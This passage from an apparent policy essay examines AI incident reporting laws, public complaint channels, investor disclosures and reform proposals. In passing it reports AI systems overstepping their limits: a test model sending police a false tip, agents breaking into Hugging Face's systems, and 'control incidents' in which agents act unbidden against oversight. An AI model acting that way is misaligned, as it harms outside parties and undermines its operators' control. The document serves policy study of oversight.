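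California would accept a report from her but could do little with it. The state's form must include fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. She could not give a good reason why her case qualifies, because a benefits system may well not run on a frontier model, and even if hers did, a refused benefit is not on the list of critical safety incidents. New York's form would have the same fields, and the office there would not have to read her answers.

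Even if the same flaw cost 100,000 carers $12,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total, their reports would not qualify under the American laws, because the model would not have made a weapon, committed a crime or evaded control. A person whose report fails for this reason suffers no credibility deficit, because nobody has doubted her. Letting the public file reports does not change which harms these laws cover.

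A parent in Europe with a complaint like the Utah mother's could use a more suitable channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*. It takes complaints in any official EU language, whereas Appeals Centre Europe works in seven. The tool covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, which appears to include ChatGPT. But it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the part of the Act that requires developers to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has a separate channel for those breaches, open only to companies that build products on somebody else's model. The parent therefore could not use either channel to complain that OpenAI had failed to report what happened to her son.

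She would also have to give her name. Only people with a professional connection to a provider may report anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Requiring names helps officials ask follow-up questions and discourages invented reports. It may also deter people from complaining about an organisation they depend on, as the carer depends on her benefits office.

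### What companies notice and report

When only companies have to report, the record depends on what they notice and what they class as serious. If one company learns of 40% of its serious incidents and a rival with just as many learns of 20%, the first will report twice as many. A regulator who judged the companies by these totals would penalize the first for detecting more of its incidents.

Even a company that wants to report can be slow to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 a model Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The article also describes 20 incomplete visa applications that a model filed on a live State Department website, which Anthropic itself reported to the government. Such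 cases are a good argument for requiring developers to report, because an outsider who receives a strange form may not know that an AI model sent it.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models. It found that the organisations prioritise feedback about security risks over broader safety concerns, and often overlook harm to users and society when they report incidents. The prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. New York's law may help users a little, because developers will have to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new frontier model, which the Utah mother could not find.

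### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States already have to disclose AI risks to the public, but only those that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* tests how well these disclosures cover the harm that people suffer. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and it agreed closely with a human coder (kappa of about 0.9). For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after, the researchers checked whether those filings mentioned the type of risk that had led to harm.

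| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only afterwards | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before | 7 (0.4%) |
| Neither before nor after | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had not disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 55% of cases. They reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases (1.7%).

The gaps depend on the kind of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to the company's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one. Companies might disclose more system failures simply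 because they list more risks of that kind, so the researchers tested this by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 29% of the harms to society, but they actually did so for 1%.

The researchers infer that a harm appears in the filings once somebody can make it expensive for the company. This fits the Turkish case, since readers who lose a newspaper have nobody to sue. It fits discrimination less well, because people can sue over that, yet filings omitted 85% of pre-2024 incidents in which discrimination or toxic content affected groups or society. The researchers had no data on what each incident cost, so they could not test the explanation directly.

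The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in companies' warnings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this may largely reflect broader warnings. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. For 88% of the incidents that companies covered both before and after they happened, the wording stayed the same or changed only in general terms. A warning that "our AI may be biased" would count as covering the carer's case, though it contains nothing she or anyone like her had reported.

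The study also excludes companies that do not file with the US regulator. One of these, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. A company that omits a risk from its filings has not necessarily broken the law, because investors may reasonably not care about that risk.

### Proposals and federal plans in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI governance think tank GovAI, cites the case as evidence that current rules miss important failures. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

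GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The investigation that followed the breach was voluntary and limited, and it left important questions open. GovAI also recommends that the duty to report cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that developers keep specified data. It wants governments to try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. These changes would make it harder for a developer to be the only judge of its own failure. But none of the seven recommendations concerns reports from the public, so an investigator would still mostly start from what companies had noticed.

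In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act covers too few organisations. A threshold based on computing power misses AI agents, whose risk depends more on how independently they act, which tools they have and where people use them. Developers who release a model for anyone to download also cannot see what goes wrong afterwards. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain. They also call for common standards for reports, rules on conflicts of interest, and infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, because the Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

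Their proposal would do more for the carer than GovAI's. If it covered public services, the supplier and the benefits office might both have to report, regardless of the model's size. But they would still be reporting on themselves, and a benefits office that thinks its refusals are correct would see no harm to report.

The federal process in the United States is also for reports from developers. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official at the Department of War in charge of designing a process for this. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Such an event counts even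 if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition does not cover harm to a user from a chatbot that stays within its operator's limits.

As of early November, Hoefer describes the system for reporting AI incidents as unfinished, with an unresolved conflict between candour and liability. A frank report helps to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff can also use it to show what the company knew and when.

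### Narrow duties or open channels

Supporters of narrow reporting duties want officials to hear quickly about the worst dangers. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting timely, actionable information about large-scale risks, such as biological and cyber attacks, to the right people. An office waiting for reports of an escaped model has good reason not to want thousands of complaints about rude chatbots coming through the same channel.

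Reading the public's reports would be a substantial but manageable amount of work. If the public sent 10,000 reports a year and each took 20 minutes to read, the office would need about 3,300 hours, or two full-time staff. If only 1% of the reports were useful, it would spend about 33 hours reading for each useful one. The office could put developers' reports in a separate, faster queue so that the public's reports did not delay its response to an emergency.

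Weak complaints can also be strong evidence together. Suppose a sound benefits system draws about 10 complaints a year and a faulty one about 20. Under the usual model for counts of independent events, a year with exactly 20 complaints is about 48 times as probable if the system is faulty:

(20/10)²⁰ × e^−(20 − 10) ≈ 48

An official would learn very little from any one of those complaints. The calculation fails if the complaints are not independent, for example because someone organised a campaign, or if nobody knows how many complaints a system that works properly attracts. But it shows why an authority might want reports that prove nothing individually. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early detection of "potentially harmful patterns" as one purpose of incident reporting, and claimants' reports may reveal such a pattern before the supplier sees it.

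Governments can combine mandatory reporting with voluntary channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, discusses mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels in one framework, and counts users and victims among those who may report. It is harder to decide what officials owe the people who use the voluntary channel. A duty to acknowledge each report, record its category and publish the totals would cost far less than a duty to investigate every one, and it would prevent New York's problem of reports that leave no trace.

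### Whether open channels reach unheard people

The European Commission expects individuals' complaints to be "an essential contribution" to enforcing the Act, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. No published evidence yet shows who complains under any of these laws. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will give anonymous totals of reviewed incidents, so it may not even show how many reports came from the public.

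Older open channels give mixed evidence. Anyone may submit to the AI Incident Database, but a small group of people, led by the database's own editors, submits most of the reports. Complaints to the FTC are more encouraging because they include detailed accounts from people who seem to have had no help from a lawyer or journalist. But there were few complaints, and nobody knows how the people who filed them differ from those who suffered similar harm and didn't complain. In the EU's system for content disputes, civil society groups made Lithuania one of the leading sources of cases, which suggests that help from an organisation may matter more than a legal right to complain.

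An authority could test this fairly easily for benefits claims. It could survey a random sample of people whose claims an AI system had helped to refuse, and ask whether they thought the decision was wrong, whether they knew they could complain, and whether they did. It could then offer half of a new sample help from an advice centre, and see whether the help led people to complain who would otherwise have said nothing.
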